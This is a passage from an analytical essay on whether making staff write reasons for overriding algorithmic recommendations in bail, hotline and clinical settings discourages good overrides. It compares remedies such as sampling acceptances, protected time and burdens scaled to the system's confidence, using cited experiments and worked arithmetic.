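But the burden may not affect everyone equally. If strict judges dislike paperwork and lenient ones don't mind it, only the strict judges will override less. Following the algorithm more often can also preserve its unfairness. About a third of the judges in the bail study had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. A form would discourage the fairer judges' overrides along with the biased ones.

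An agency can look for bias without making overrides harder. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. Software can do this using the decisions it already records. Tracking can reveal a pattern, but someone still has to find out what caused it and act on it.

### What a low override rate can prove

Another objection is that managers may take a low override rate as proof that the system works, when the burden of overriding has discouraged people from disagreeing. In a related practice that Green documents, agencies and vendors often cite employees' freedom to override an algorithm as a safeguard against its errors, while also promoting the algorithm as better than human judgement. An agency that reasons this way can treat frequent overrides as a sign of healthy discretion and rare ones as a sign of accuracy, so no override rate would count against the system.

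The override rate may also matter legally. Some of the European guidance that Green reviews warns that regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, so an agency that makes overrides harder could weaken its claim that a person is making the decisions.

The defender can answer that this is an argument against misusing the override rate, and that an agency can keep the form if it also checks acceptances. That reply is fair only if the agency does check them, since an audit of overrides leaves out the errors that staff accepted.

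### Comparing the remedies

An agency could respond to these objections in several ways without giving up on written reasons. The table gives the main premise or objection that each remedy addresses:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for every decision | A one-sided burden may remove good overrides | A randomised experiment with students |
| Reasons for a random sample of acceptances | A low override rate may hide missed errors | Sampling arithmetic |
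| Recording the reason afterwards | A burden can delay the correction of a serious error | Reasoning about when the work falls |
| Protected time | The reviewer bears the burden but little of the harm | The threshold model |
| A burden scaled to the system's uncertainty | The system isn't equally accurate in every case | Experiments on showing people a system's confidence |

Requiring reasons for every decision has the most direct support. In Tao and colleagues' study, students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones. But the requirement didn't make everyone think. Students who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of about two minutes if they had to give reasons and about one minute if they didn't, so some of them spent the extra minute writing reasons for accepting everything.

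Making people think before they accept advice doesn't always work for harder judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three ways of forcing them to think failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. A hotline's supervisors therefore might not benefit as the students did.

The amount of writing also matters. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask students for 50 to 75 words on each piece of AI output they accept or reject. At a hotline with 80 recommendations a day, that would be 4,000 to 6,000 words. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for clinical software, would record each acceptance, change or rejection with one or two clicks, because even ten seconds per recommendation would be too much for a clinician who handles dozens an hour. This would keep the net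 burden small, but a colleague couldn't learn much from a click about why someone disagreed.

Asking staff to explain a random sample of their acceptances would help managers find missed errors, but overriding would still take much more work than accepting. If a reason takes three minutes to write and staff must write one for every override and a tenth of acceptances, they would spend an average of 3 minutes per override and 18 seconds per acceptance.

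Asking staff to explain a sample of a tenth of all decisions, overrides included, would remove that difference. At an office with 80 recommendations a day, staff would spend 24 minutes writing eight reasons. If they overrode a fifth of the recommendations, explaining every override would take 48 minutes. The software should select decisions for the sample only after staff have made them, so that nobody can avoid writing a reason by choosing the other answer. However, nine in ten overrides would have no reason on file, which would be a serious loss if a child later came to harm.

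Recording the reason afterwards lets an override take effect immediately, so a patient doesn't wait while a doctor types. But the doctor still has to do the work, and she may avoid some overrides if she expects a lot of forms at the end of her shift. Giving the reason afterwards is also too late to affect the decision. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface designs, found that asking users for their own feedback had mixed effects, and one participant had already made up their mind by the time they were asked.

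Protected time is part of the working day that the office sets aside for checking recommendations and writing reasons. This makes the extra work less of a burden for the reviewer, although the employer still pays for the time. It works only if she can't use the time for anything else, because otherwise every form still takes minutes she would rather spend on other work. *SimClinician* (2025), a computer simulation of psychologists working with AI, suggests that time pressure matters. Adding a confirmation step made the simulated psychologists accept more of the AI's suggestions but slowed their decisions only slightly. Short time limits sped up decisions with or without the step. These results depend on the designers' assumptions about how psychologists behave.

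If the burden were scaled to uncertainty, reviewers would have to fill out a form only when overriding recommendations the system is confident about. Suppose the system is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 24 of them, and unsure in the other 200 and wrong in 60 of them. Reviewers could then correct 60 of the 84 errors without a form. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, only about 17 of the 84 errors would be among the 200 unsure cases.

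This remedy therefore depends on confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) found that people made better decisions when an AI system's confidence did this well. They also show that a less accurate system can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence is more informative. In *Engaging with AI*, showing people the system's confidence also improved their performance. Both results concern the information people saw, and neither experiment made overriding harder in some cases than in others.

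*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a related design that shows a yellow flag when the model's uncertainty is high, to make the decision-maker pause. An agency could use a flag like this to slow acceptance of doubtful recommendations and a scaled form to slow overrides of high-confidence ones, so that disagreeing is easiest where the system is most likely to be wrong.

Neither design would help when wrong data lead a system to report high confidence. If the software has mixed up two patients, it may report high confidence in a recommendation that is right for one but dangerous for the other. An agency could let reviewers report a factual error such as "wrong patient" with one click, suspend the recommendation immediately, and have someone else check the report afterwards.
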